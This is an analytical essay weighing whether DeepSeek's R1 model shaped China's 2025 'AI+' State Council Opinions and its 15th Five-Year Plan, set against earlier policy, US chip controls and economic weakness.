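# Did DeepSeek shape China's 2025 "AI+" plan and its 15th Five-Year Plan?

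## The two policy documents and the release of DeepSeek's models

DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, China, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a language model that came close to the best American systems and that anyone could download and run. In August, China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan for the AI+ initiative, a campaign to build AI into every industry and public service. In October, the Central Committee of the Communist Party adopted its guidance for the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers the whole economy from 2026 to 2030.

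The premier announced an AI+ initiative in March 2024, before R1's release, in the Government Work Report (the annual statement of policy to the legislature), as China Electronics News' *全产业链推动实施“人工智能+”行动* (2024) noted that month. The August 2025 plan has one section on open-source AI and another that calls for more efficient ways of training models, which could suggest DeepSeek's influence, since R1 was open and cheap to run. But DeepSeek had only about six months after R1's release to affect the text, which was approved on 31 July 2025 according to SESEC, a European office that follows Chinese standards policy.

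### DeepSeek, V3 and R1

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which also funds it. In *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University study of Chinese AI models, Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) find that the company succeeded with little or no direct help from the state. It gained political recognition only after AI developers had noticed its V3 model, when Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium.

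In October 2022 the United States stopped the sale to China of the most powerful chips for training language models, which put DeepSeek at a disadvantage. A month later the American company OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and Chinese commentators asked why the breakthrough had not happened in China, where the State Council had published a plan in 2017 to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama, a model from the American company Meta.

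DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. Both are foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and used by others to build applications. R1 is also a reasoning model, which means it writes out intermediate steps before answering. This helps most with mathematics and other problems that take several steps to solve.

R1's low running cost comes largely from a design known as a mixture of experts. The network consists of many smaller sub-networks, the "experts", and only a few of them work on each piece of text. R1 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers, set during training, that determine the model's output) but uses only 37 billion of them at a time, which makes the design attractive to a company short of chips. The French company Mistral had used the design before DeepSeek did, but Meinhardt and colleagues credit DeepSeek with a particularly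 effective version, with many small experts and some that process all the text.

V3's licence limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use, but DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, one of the most permissive in common use. A firm or a county government could therefore run R1 on its own machines, adapt it to its own data and sell what it made. DeepSeek also published smaller models, trained to imitate R1, that need far less hardware.

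A model like this is usually called "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download, use and modify its parameters, or weights. Many developers hold that real open source also requires releasing the training data and training code, which companies seldom do. Chinese policy texts generally use "open source" for both, which makes it harder to match a clause to a particular model.

The release of DeepSeek's models alarmed foreign investors, and Nvidia, the American company that leads the market in AI chips, suffered the largest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, users liked V3 and R1 because they were free to adapt, fairly cheap to deploy and good enough for a lot of work, though not the best models for every purpose. A government that wants clinics and factories to use AI needs models with roughly those qualities.

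By the summer of 2025 DeepSeek was also one of more than a dozen Chinese organisations releasing strong open-weight models. Alibaba had been developing its Qwen models since long before R1. Synced's *The Nation Sets the Tone for “AI Plus”* (2025), a commentary in a Chinese technology outlet, cites a tally of 33 major models that Chinese developers opened up in July alone. Officials who were finishing a policy text that month had many open models to consider, so a clause praising open source need not be about DeepSeek.

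### What a State Council "opinions" document does

The August plan is a set of State Council "opinions" on carrying the AI+ initiative further, or the AI+ Opinions for short. It is Document No. 11 of 2025, dated 21 August. The State Council addressed it to the provincial governments and the ministries and published it on 26 August.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, calls documents of this type "call-and-response" in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*. The leadership issues a call that names a grand goal and lists many things that might contribute to it. The English word "Opinions" is therefore misleading, and "law" would be too, since an American statute lays down who must do what, under which authority and with how much money. Officials learn from the call that the technology is a priority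 and that their careers will benefit if they are seen to advance it. Companies and investors then join in, hoping for subsidies and friendly treatment. After the 2017 AI plan, for instance, one development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan into an AI venture fund, and a police branch in Beijing bought software for tracking people on camera. In Sheehan's view, much of this is waste, but the combined effort can still be worthwhile if the technology is general enough.

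OODA Loop's *China's State Council Issues Strategic Guidance on AI* puts more weight on obedience, describing such opinions as directives that the government expects ministries, companies and research institutes to follow. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because a province can hardly ignore the AI+ Opinions but has wide freedom in how it responds to them. The State Council (2025) tells every region to fit the work to local conditions, names the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning agency, as coordinator, and specifies no funding amounts. Three days after publication, the NDRC followed up with measures on funding and reform, according to Zhu's *China's Top Planning Agency Issues Roadmap* for the business news service Yicai.

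The western municipality of Chongqing responded in December 2025 with its own version, the Chongqing Municipal People's Government's *重庆市推动“人工智能+”行动方案* (2025), and promised to reach the national adoption target for 2027 a year early. Eight central bodies also responded that month, drawing up MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), cited here under the industry ministry because it was listed first.

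If Sheehan is right that these documents serve mainly as signals, a search for DeepSeek's influence has to consider their timing, rank and tone as well as their wording. These can matter even if nothing in the text is new.

### Fields, supporting measures and targets

The AI+ Opinions are mostly about diffusion, the term Ding uses in *China's AI Implementation Gap* for the spread of new advances across a wide range of productive processes. Ding distinguishes a country's capacity for diffusion from its capacity to produce new advances. Sheehan notes that the AI+ Opinions give relatively little attention to the most advanced models and never mention artificial general intelligence, the goal of several American laboratories.

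The State Council names six fields of application: science and technology, industry, consumption, people's livelihoods, governance, and global cooperation. It lists more specific aims under each, such as crop breeding, assisted diagnosis, and companionship for the elderly. It then sets out eight supporting measures, numbered 7 to 14.

| No. | Subject | Examples of what the State Council wants |
|---|---|---|
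| 7 | Models | New architectures, more efficient training, better ways of testing ability |
| 8 | Data | High-quality datasets, copyright rules suited to AI |
| 9 | Computing power | Domestic advances in AI chips, very large computing clusters |
| 10 | Conditions for applications | National pilot bases, common platforms for each industry |
| 11 | Open source | Open models and tools, university credit for contributions |
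| 12 | Talent | AI teaching at every level, stock options to keep skilled staff |
| 13 | Policy and law | Long-term capital, public procurement, new legislation |
| 14 | Security | Monitoring and emergency response, work on bias and false outputs |

Any influence from DeepSeek on the content should appear mainly in measures 7, 9 and 11. A passage on agricultural drones, for example, can be explained without R1.

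The targets are for the adoption rate of new-generation smart terminals and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The target for 2035 is for China to have fully entered the stage of an "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society", with no figure given.

The percentages made headlines abroad, but it is unclear what they are percentages of. In the Chinese original, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), the rate covers applications "such as" terminals and agents, so the list of things to count is open-ended. Elsewhere in the text, "smart terminals" include cars, phones, robots, household appliances and watches. The base is also unclear. When Sheehan asked a number of people, some of them Chinese specialists in law and policy, whether the rate applied to the six fields or to the whole economy, he got several different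 answers, and most added that the text does not settle it. Synced took 90% to mean nearly every industry, every organisation and most individual users. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, took it to mean applications across 90% of large parts of the economy. The United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything*, an Australian briefing, found no guidance on how to measure it.

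The Chongqing Municipal People's Government's AI plan of July 2026, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026), includes a table of thirteen indicators with columns for their 2025 levels and 2030 goals. The table lists 392 AI companies and 85 high-quality datasets in 2025, but it sets a 2030 goal of 90% for the adoption rate with only a dash for the 2025 level. The plan marks the adoption rate as "expected", while two other indicators, on illegal material in training data and on the quality of model output, are binding. Chongqing had earlier promised to pass 70% by the end of 2026.

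AI terminals may become easier to count, since China Electronics News reports that ministries introduced national standards in 2026 to define and grade them. For now, the nearest official figure is the number of generative AI users, which the Taipei Times (2025) puts at 515 million in June 2025, up 266 million in six months. The number rose sharply in the months when DeepSeek became famous, but it counts users of chatbots and similar tools, a quantity that does not appear in the AI+ Opinions. Sheehan regards the targets as gestures, which seems right, so they are poor evidence that anyone had calculated what R1 made possible.

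### How a five-year plan comes about

The other document, the 15th Five-Year Plan, came out of a slower process, which the HKUST Li & Fung Supply Chain Institute's *CPC Recommendations for the 15th Five-Year Plan* describes. The Party's Central Committee first adopted its Recommendations, which set priorities and general direction, at its Fourth Plenum, a full meeting held on 20–23 October 2025. The NDRC then drafts the plan itself, called the Outline, from those Recommendations. The State Council presented the draft to the legislature in March 2026 with a summary, *Main Objectives and Major Tasks for the 15th Five-Year Plan Period*. According to the summary, the Outline turns the Party's objectives into 20 main indicators. The legislature adopted the Outline on 12 March (China Daily, 2026).

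The question of DeepSeek's influence mainly concerns the Recommendations, because the Party chose the direction there. The Outline came fourteen months after R1, when the AI+ Opinions were already in force, so a clause on AI in the Outline could easily come from the Opinions without any direct influence from DeepSeek.

AI is a small part even of the Recommendations. The Strategist's *China’s five-year plan confronts economic reform amid geopolitical competition* (2025) describes a document that also covers local government debt, the housing market, birth rates, the armed forces and Taiwan. The Recommendations list a modern industrial system as the first priority, followed closely by self-reliance in science and technology. Self-reliance means not depending on foreign suppliers for key technology, which in AI is above all chips. A strong Chinese model serves this goal in software. It does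 less to reduce dependence on foreign chips, although a model that needs fewer chips eases the shortage.

### Three possible answers

Sheehan and Singer both wrote about the AI+ Opinions within weeks of publication. Neither goes so far as to claim that the leadership saw DeepSeek, a small company, succeed with open weights and few chips and then wrote its method into national policy. Singer mentions DeepSeek mainly to say that the AI+ initiative came before the company's rise.

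The content of the two documents may instead predate R1. The United States Studies Centre treats the AI+ Opinions as a continuation of the 2017 AI plan, and Meinhardt and colleagues trace official support for open-source AI back to the same plan. The motive may also predate R1. Trivium China, in *The AI Plus initiative*, interprets the Opinions as an attempt to find a new source of growth while the workforce shrinks, and quotes the NDRC on raising productivity. On this view, the two documents would have been much the same if DeepSeek had failed.

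The remaining possibility is that DeepSeek changed the leadership's confidence and pace but not its direction. Sheehan's chronology supports this. He writes that for most of 2023 China's internet regulator in effect blocked the wide release of language models, and afterwards it kept companies waiting months for permission. It began to loosen in 2024, but the government did not fully embrace these companies until DeepSeek's success in early 2025. Researchers also noticed a change of tone in the Outline. MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) quotes one of them, Meicen Sun, who recalls that five years earlier Chinese science policymakers still talked about catching up. DeepSeek is a plausible cause of that change, but not the only one.

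Comparing the two plans with earlier policy documents can partly show whether DeepSeek shaped their content or only the government's confidence and pace. If DeepSeek shaped the content, the clauses on open source, foundation models and self-reliance should have no close precedent from before January 2025. If it affected only confidence and pace, similar clauses should appear in earlier documents, and the differences should be in the rank of the issuing body, the timing and the firmness of the wording.

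## The case that DeepSeek shaped the plans

People who credit DeepSeek with influence on the two plans make one of two claims. The first is that the leadership learned from DeepSeek's success that open models are an advantage, and the drafters wrote that lesson into the AI+ Opinions. The second is that after R1, leaders who had thought China was behind in AI believed it had more or less caught up, and this confidence led them to push the technology harder.

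### Open source as the lesson of DeepSeek

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, makes the claim about content most plainly in *China's New AI Plan*. The article compares the AI+ Opinions with the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, released about five weeks earlier, and finds that both governments treat leadership in open source as a strategic asset. It calls China's support for open source "the lesson Beijing took from the DeepSeek moment", meaning that China's advantage lies in developers who share their work and build on it quickly. ChinaTalk thinks the American plan's passage on open models came from the same shock.

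Some Chinese researchers had drawn much the same lesson by the spring. In *Thoughts on AI innovation and open source development*, an article in the journal of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Wu (2025) recommended learning from DeepSeek's low costs, which reduce the influence of whoever controls the most powerful chips, and from its openness, which lets any industry install the models for itself.

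Three researchers at the CCID Research Institute, a think tank under the industry ministry, drew policy advice from DeepSeek's rise in a memo dated 1 April 2025, *开源大模型DeepSeek实现三个“首次” 应借助开源顺势推动AI普惠化平权化发展* (2025), which China's Ministry of Commerce hosts online. They argue that DeepSeek opened a second path for developing large models, one that depends less on computing power, and compare R1 to Android, the open-source phone system that many manufacturers built on. By their count, more than ten Chinese chip makers had already adapted their products to DeepSeek's models, and nearly 20 carmakers had announced partnerships. The researchers urge the government to encourage firms and institutes to build on open models, to put those models to work in every industry, to create high-quality datasets and to teach the public how to use AI. The AI+ Opinions, which the State Council approved four months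 later, include measures on all of these.

The memo is good evidence that advice based explicitly on DeepSeek was circulating in official channels in time for the drafters to use it. It does not show that they used it. Datasets and AI education are staples of Chinese AI policy, and official support for open source goes back to the 2017 AI plan. ChinaTalk does not identify anyone in Beijing who took the lesson. It quotes one participant in the drafting, Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, but on a different subject. Zhou said the drafters agreed throughout that a lack of development would be the biggest safety risk.

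The claim would be much stronger if an official had said that DeepSeek changed the government's mind about open source. Lou Qinjian, spokesman for the national legislature, came closest on 4 March 2025. According to *DeepSeek's success proves China's innovative, open, sharing approach* (Fan, 2025), he told reporters that the breakthroughs of DeepSeek and similar companies showed that this approach was "the right choice". Lou was presenting DeepSeek as proof that a policy China had already chosen was right, and he spoke for a body that did not write the AI+ Opinions.

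### Carnegie's cycle of confidence and control

Singer and Sheehan set out the fuller theory behind the claim about confidence in a July 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a month before the AI+ Opinions appeared. In their model, Chinese AI policy since 2017 has depended on how strong the leadership believes Chinese AI to be and how well the economy is doing. Leaders loosen the rules and use AI to help the economy when they feel behind or badly need growth, and tighten their control over companies and content when they feel strong and can tolerate some disruption.

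| Period | Confidence in Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go Era", 2017 to early 2020 | China sees itself as catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| "Crackdown Era", 2020 to late 2022 | High, with Chinese firms leading in facial recognition | Growth of 8.4% in 2021 | Fines for technology firms, rules on algorithms |
| "Catch-Up Era", late 2022 to early 2025 | Low after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules for generative AI |
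| "Crossroads Era", from early 2025 | High after R1 | Weak | Unsettled |

The first period fits the model imperfectly, because the government left companies alone even though the economy was healthy. Singer and Sheehan attribute this to the belief that China had to catch up, which suggests that confidence matters more than growth. Four periods are also very few for testing the model.

In their account, R1 opened the fourth period because it "seemingly" convinced the leadership that China had largely closed the gap that ChatGPT revealed. Their evidence is mostly that leaders invited AI pioneers to high-level meetings, encouraged local governments to deploy AI faster and promised better AI laws. The argument is a little circular, because they infer the leadership's confidence from the policies that this confidence is supposed to explain.

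Confidence and the economy now push policy in opposite directions. Singer and Sheehan do not predict which will have the stronger effect, but they expect renewed confidence to bring back some control, and more if the economy recovers. They report several early signs of tighter control. Authorities in DeepSeek's home province, Zhejiang, reportedly screened investors before they could meet the company's leaders and told headhunters not to approach its staff. Some employees reportedly had to hand in their passports. In March 2025 regulators adopted rules requiring companies to label AI-generated content, and the government was also planning digital IDs that would give it more user data and companies less.

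Carnegie's model makes it hard to attribute the AI+ Opinions to R1. If R1 made the leadership confident, and confidence leads to control, R1 should have produced a stricter document. But ChinaTalk describes the Opinions as about as optimistic about technology as the Party could be at the time, with AI safety risks confined to one item near the end and a call for regulators to tolerate mistakes. Under that model, this looks more like the effect of a weak economy than of R1.

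Zhou's remark about the drafting supports the same conclusion. Zhang Linghan, a leading Chinese scholar of AI law, had used nearly the same phrase to title an analysis of the 2023 rules on generative AI. Regulators had softened those rules because China was behind. So at least one drafter of the AI+ Opinions was still using language from the years when China was catching up.

Confidence could still have mattered in a way the cycle leaves out. A government that fears what chatbots might tell people will restrict them, and it may relax once it trusts domestic companies to control their models. Singer and Sheehan think China now seems confident that it can control what its models produce. They note, however, that the internet regulator registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 in 2023, so much of the relaxation came before R1.

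Sheehan nevertheless dates the government's full embrace of AI companies to DeepSeek's success, and calls the AI+ Opinions the clearest and highest-level signal of it. His judgement deserves weight because he has followed these policies closely for years. But he also co-wrote the Carnegie paper, so his view and the paper should not count as independent support.

### Meetings and speeches from January to April 2025

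Premier Li Qiang held a symposium with Liang Wenfeng and other guests on 20 January, the day DeepSeek released R1. Li called it to hear opinions on the draft Government Work Report, according to Xinhua's *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025), and the guests included people from education, culture, health and sport. A Reuters report, Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation*, describes Liang as a youthful figure among grey-haired academics, officials and heads of state-owned conglomerates. Li's office must have invited Liang before R1 came out, on the strength of V3 and the company's earlier work, so the invitation cannot have been a reaction to R1's worldwide success. A draft of the report also existed by then. Liang had a chance to influence it, but only by giving his opinion.

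Singer and Sheehan cite Xi Jinping's meeting with business leaders on 17 February as an example of the leadership's new attention to AI pioneers. The guests also included Alibaba founder Jack Ma, whose business empire had been a main target of the crackdown on technology firms. Sheehan notes elsewhere that the Party had been trying to win back private companies since mid-2023, so Xi had reasons other than DeepSeek to hold such a meeting.

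The Government Work Report provides firmer evidence because its wording changed. Li delivered the finished *Report on the Work of the Government* (2025) on 5 March. In the official English summary, *Chinese robots show skills* (2025), the government promises to support "the extensive application of large-scale AI models" under the AI+ initiative. In the Xinhua article *AI in spotlight at China's "two sessions"*, Yao, Zhao and Huang (2025) point out that large models had never appeared in the annual report before, and describe them as "represented by DeepSeek". That description is the journalists' own. Still, the new term entered the premier's most important speech of the year six weeks after R1, which is probably the best sign that DeepSeek affected official language. But ChatGPT had made large models a national concern more than two years earlier, and the term may already have been in the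 January draft.

Chen Changsheng, one of the report's drafters, explained the passage to the press on the same day. According to China Electronics News, he said China was continuing the AI+ initiative to seize the opportunity of "this" breakthrough in AI technology and combine it with the country's manufacturing strengths and huge market. He may have meant DeepSeek, or generative AI in general. The newspaper mentions DeepSeek in its own introduction, alongside the robots that danced on television at the Spring Festival gala. CGTN's *China seizes AI breakthroughs to drive industry and household adoption* (2025) and China Policy's *government work report reaffirms AI+ initiative* also use DeepSeek as background.

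Chen also warned against too much "private deployment", in which each customer installs a model on its own machines as a separate project, because it fragments the market. The freedom to do this was a large part of R1's appeal to local governments and firms, so his warning fits badly with the idea that the government was simply adopting DeepSeek's approach.

DeepSeek came up often that week. Wu Qing, the head of the securities regulator, credited it with helping to raise the value of Chinese assets, but he also remarked that anyone who didn't mention DeepSeek would seem behind the times, which is a good reason to discount passing mentions. Liu Shangxi, a political adviser, was more specific. He praised the company's open model for giving the general public access to advanced technology, though advisers do not write State Council documents.

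On 25 April the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, held a study session on AI. The Beijing Institute of Technology's *5月份全校师生理论学习指南* (2025), a reading guide for the university's staff and students, made Xi's remarks at the session compulsory reading for May. The official headline stressed self-reliance, a focus on applications, and "healthy and orderly" development. The first two became main themes of the AI+ Opinions, and the third fits Carnegie's expectation of more control. Xi also warned that AI could bring unprecedented risks. The China analyst Bill Bishop titled his commentary "April Politburo Study Session on AI Is Bad News for Nvidia". If he was right that the session was largely about chips, American export controls explain its emphasis on self-reliance better than DeepSeek does.

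### Free models for provinces short of money

DeepSeek may have mattered most by making the AI+ initiative affordable. Singer and Sheehan point out that it would make no economic sense for every province to train its own advanced model. A province can instead adapt a good open model to, say, hospital records or factory maintenance at a fraction of the cost. That saving matters more when money is short, and Sheehan cites figures showing government revenue falling from about 25% of GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025. Free models made it easier for the State Council to ask provinces to apply AI everywhere without specifying any funding.

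Local governments and state-owned firms rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models in the months after R1, with little prompting. The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Deploys DeepSeek Across Local Governments* reproduces a Chinese think tank's map of deployments in government departments across the country. Singer and Sheehan mention doctors who used DeepSeek to help plan treatment, hotel groups that used it for customer service and officials who used it in searches for missing people. They compare the rush to the months after the 2017 AI plan, when officials also wanted to be seen promoting AI. The State Council therefore had half a year of examples to look at when it approved the AI+ Opinions.

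Those examples may not have amounted to much. A few months later, Ding's newsletter, ChinAI, described DeepSeek's adoption as "shallow, narrow, and slow", a verdict that Sheehan quotes with approval. Hospitals and factories still need chips to run a free model and skilled people to connect it to their systems. Chips in particular were scarce, and Singer and Sheehan thought the shortage might even delay DeepSeek's next model. DeepSeek could still have helped prompt the AI+ Opinions, if officials concluded from its shallow adoption that enthusiasm alone was not enough.

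Private investors were less impressed than officials. Venture funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, according to the Carnegie paper. Sheehan's figures, from a Chinese data provider, cover a longer period:

| Year | AI investments | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 974 | about $25 billion |
| 2024 | 510 | $8.6 billion |
| 2025, to early September | 507 | $5.7 billion |

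The number of deals was recovering in 2025, but the total invested was on course only to match the previous year's. R1 may have given the leadership confidence, but it did not bring back the private capital that funded earlier campaigns of this kind. The state had to take the lead, which again suggests that economic weakness was a large part of the motive.

A province could also have built its applications on Alibaba's Qwen, which Singer and Sheehan name alongside DeepSeek. DeepSeek made the possibility of building such applications widely known, which probably sped up their development.

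### Credit for DeepSeek in the Five-Year Plan

Analysts who credit DeepSeek with changing policy are mostly referring to the AI+ initiative or the general mood. GZERO Media, for instance, wrote in spring 2025 that the company's breakthrough had "reshaped Beijing's tech strategy". It then listed new models from Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and the start-up Manus, which are evidence of a change among companies more than in government.

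Analysts gave other explanations for the priorities of the Fourth Plenum, which adopted the Recommendations in October. Katja Drinhausen of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, called them "a straight continuation" of earlier ones, apart from slight tweaks, and traced them to the Third Plenum of July 2024, six months before R1. China Policy's *Fourth Plenum Communiqué* attributes the push for self-reliance to Western sanctions, especially in semiconductors and rare earths. DeepSeek could still have raised confidence and led China to pursue the same priorities more ambitiously, but it would then have played a much smaller part in the Five-Year Plan than in the AI+ Opinions.

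In January 2026, Premier Li held another symposium to hear views on the draft Five-Year Plan. The AI company represented was MiniMax, a DeepSeek rival. Its chief executive was only the second person from an AI company to attend the premier's symposium, after Liang, according to Yicai Global's *MiniMax CEO, Eight Others Speak on China's 15th Five-Year Plan*. DeepSeek may have helped other AI companies get invited, but by January the Party had already set the plan's direction.

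## The case that earlier policy and other pressures shaped the plans

The AI+ initiative had a name, an economic purpose and at least two provincial-level plans before DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. On the continuity view, the State Council would have issued something like the AI+ Opinions even if DeepSeek had never become famous, and the government's urgency came from older pressures, mainly ChatGPT, American chip controls and a weak economy.

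### From "Internet+" to "AI+"

The State Council had run a similar campaign before. In July 2015 it issued opinions on "Internet+", a drive to bring the internet into traditional industries. The opinions called for integrating the internet "with all areas of the economy and society", according to DigiChina's translation, *State Council Guiding Opinions Concerning Vigorously Moving Forward the “Internet Plus” Plan* (2015). AI was the last of the eleven actions they listed. The AI+ Opinions open with a call to integrate AI "with all sectors and domains of the economy and society", in the English text that accompanies Geopolitechs' *China Releases “AI Plus” Policy*.

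A three-year plan for AI followed in 2016, under the Internet+ campaign. Its priorities included smart homes, self-driving cars, wearables and robots, according to a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University (*“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan*). The AI+ Opinions mention much the same products.

The 2017 AI plan made AI a national priority in its own right and set a goal of AI industries worth more than 1 trillion yuan (about $148 billion), according to the State Council of China's official English summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017).

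*‘AI +’ Initiatives Multiply After Years of Experimentation* (Hope, 2025), a Jamestown Foundation article, gives the fullest history of the "AI+" label. The 2017 plan did not use the label, but within weeks Chinese journalists were writing about "AI+ education". Shanghai adopted it in 2019 for a pilot zone covering manufacturing, transport and daily life, and Beijing's city government promised "AI+ health" in 2020. National leaders used a near-synonym, "Intelligence+", in the 2019 Government Work Report, as the commentary *“智能+”更应重视安全挑战* (2019) noted. Hope considers this history typical of Chinese policymaking, in which local governments experiment with an idea for years before the central government adopts it.

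The history shows that DeepSeek did not give the government the idea of spreading AI through the economy. It is weaker evidence that the government was committed to doing so, because adding an "AI+" label takes no effort. There were already "AI+ traffic lights" by 2018, and in February 2025 a Zhejiang University professor quoted by Hope still called most such combinations superficial.

### The start of the initiative in 2024

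China launched the national initiative on 5 March 2024, the day the premier delivered the Government Work Report, according to Xinhua's *China to launch AI Plus initiative* (2024). The July 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper by Singer and Sheehan incorrectly dates the launch to that December's Central Economic Work Conference, the annual meeting where China's leaders set economic priorities for the coming year.

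The premier gave the initiative only a clause in that speech, between promises of more research on big data and AI and of internationally competitive digital industries. But officials had already been preparing for it. The head of the NDRC had just toured AI companies and research institutes, Zheng (2024) reported in *China's 'two sessions' 2024* for the South China Morning Post.

Later that month Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science and technology, explained the initiative at a forum in Beijing. According to the China Development Research Foundation's summary of his speech, he discussed it as part of the work that followed the 2017 AI plan. He said the government would build major demonstration projects and open up new areas of the "intelligent economy", a term the State Council also used for its 2030 and 2035 goals in the AI+ Opinions.

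At the December conference, the leaders put AI+ on the agenda for 2025, calling for the initiative to go ahead and for "future industries" to grow. The Beijing Municipal Science & Technology Commission's *关于《北京市加快推动“人工智能+新材料”创新发展行动计划（2025-2027年）（征求意见稿）》的起草说明* cites that call as a reason for the city's plan on AI and new materials. The conference ended on 12 December, two weeks before DeepSeek released V3 and more than five weeks before it released R1. The premier's promise in March 2025 to continue the initiative can therefore be explained without DeepSeek, although his new reference to large models might not be.

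### Official support for open source before R1

The 2017 plan endorsed open source. According to Meinhardt and colleagues, the government at the time saw open collaboration as a way to pool the strengths of universities, companies and the state. In October 2023 the foreign ministry added a diplomatic motive with its Global AI Governance Initiative, which promoted open-source AI as part of every country's equal right to the technology, an implicit contrast with American export controls and closed models.

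Support for open-source software in 2017 is only a partial precedent for the AI+ Opinions, because it did not commit anyone to giving away the weights of a leading language model, a product that hardly existed then.

Beijing's city government came much closer in July 2024, six months before DeepSeek released R1. One sentence of its AI+ plan, translated in CSET's *Beijing Municipal Action Plan to Promote "AI+" (2024-2025)* (2024), encourages companies to develop large foundation models that are open source and "independently controllable", a Chinese policy term for technology that foreigners cannot cut off. The plan also supports cloud platforms where developers can share models and datasets. DeepSeek had released an earlier open model, V2, in May 2024, but Alibaba had open models too, and Beijing's officials did not need either company's example to want Chinese models that others could build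 on.

Henan, a large inland province, published its own plan in October 2024, the Henan Provincial Government's *河南省推动“人工智能+”行动计划（2024—2026 年）* (2024). Both governments set numerical goals:

| Goal | Beijing, by the end of 2025 | Henan, by the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | 3 to 5 | 2 to 3 |
| Models for particular industries | 100 | More than 20 |
| Successful or model applications | 1,000 | About 100 |

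Beijing offered up to 50 million yuan for each major project, as well as vouchers that companies could spend on using or installing models. Its plan was in some ways more concrete than the one the State Council issued a year later.

The goals also suggest that DeepSeek may have weakened provinces' interest in building their own foundation models. Even Henan wanted its own in 2024, but R1 made this duplication of effort harder to justify. The aim of putting AI into hospitals and factories was the same before and after R1.

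### DeepSeek's rise without state money

Meinhardt and colleagues think the government's role in DeepSeek's development was indirect, even if the state had backed open source since 2017. It did more to create good conditions for open-model developers than to subsidise them, mainly by educating a large pool of engineers and paying for public research. It also supported the construction of computing infrastructure. DeepSeek drew on the engineers, but a hedge fund financed it.

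So the policy did not directly produce DeepSeek, nor did DeepSeek produce the policy. This supports the view that the open-source clauses continued earlier policy. But that earlier policy had achieved little with some companies. Baidu's chief executive was one of China's strongest advocates of closed models throughout the years that official texts praised openness. Baidu did not release its Ernie 4.5 models openly until June 2025, which Meinhardt and colleagues attribute to competitive pressure from successful open models. Officials may have noticed that competition from DeepSeek and its rivals changed Baidu's approach after eight years of official encouragement had not.

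### The official reasons for the two documents

Premier Li Qiang chaired the meeting that approved the AI+ Opinions on 31 July 2025, according to Trivium China's *State Council approves “AI Plus” initiative to boost industry adoption* (2025). It is unclear when drafting began. Officials may have written much of the text before R1's release if they started soon after the March 2024 announcement, but they wrote all of it afterward if they started after the Government Work Report of March 2025.

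According to ChinaTalk, many parts of the bureaucracy probably contributed, since the text covers topics from industrial research to methods in philosophy. Zhou Hui, the drafter who reported a consensus that lack of development was the biggest safety risk, works on AI governance at a law institute. Even specialists in regulation therefore seem to have put development ahead of caution.

An NDRC official gave the public reasons in August. AI was moving from experiments to real value, the official said, but people disagreed about its role, supply did not match demand, and "last-mile" obstacles kept it out of everyday use. These remarks, in Economic Information Daily's *Six Priorities and Eight Foundational Support Capabilities Highlighted* (2025), do not mention DeepSeek. Neither do the NDRC's answers to reporters in GMT8 Press' *National Development and Reform Commission* (2025), where the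 agency presents the measures as a response to problems companies had raised.

One of those problems was a lack of activity in open-source communities. The NDRC was describing a weakness that needed fixing, whereas ChinaTalk's view is that Beijing had learned from DeepSeek to see its open-source community as an advantage. These could both be true if a few laboratories were releasing excellent models while few other developers contributed to them, but DeepSeek's success plays no part in the official explanation.

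Chinese officials seldom credit a private company with changing national policy, so their silence about DeepSeek doesn't prove that it had no influence. At least one senior NDRC official did mention recent models. Liu Liehong, who belongs to the agency's leadership group and heads the National Data Administration, spoke at the same Beijing forum in March 2025. According to the China Development Research Foundation's summary, he said that new large models and AI agents had again drawn the world's attention. He almost certainly included DeepSeek among them. But he used the point to argue for better data, which his own office was already promoting.

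The Recommendations for the Five-Year Plan can be traced to earlier policy even more clearly. A month before the Fourth Plenum, Hope suggested that the new plan might be the first to make AI+ a major initiative. Hope based this on the history of the label and did not mention DeepSeek. Drinhausen also links the Recommendations to earlier policy, in this case the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets the country's economic and social direction for years ahead.

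### ChatGPT, chip controls and the economy

ChatGPT gave the leadership a reason to hurry more than two years before R1. It also changed which officials were in charge. The internet regulator's draft rules of April 2023 would have required AI developers to guarantee the truth and accuracy of all their training data, which was practically impossible. Scholars and companies objected, and the final version in July was milder. The NDRC's signature came second of seven, after the internet regulator's, and the Carnegie Endowment paper treats the order of signatures as a measure of influence. The NDRC, whose main job is economic growth, thus gained a leading role in AI because China was behind and its economy was weak. Two years later it was coordinating the AI+ Opinions.

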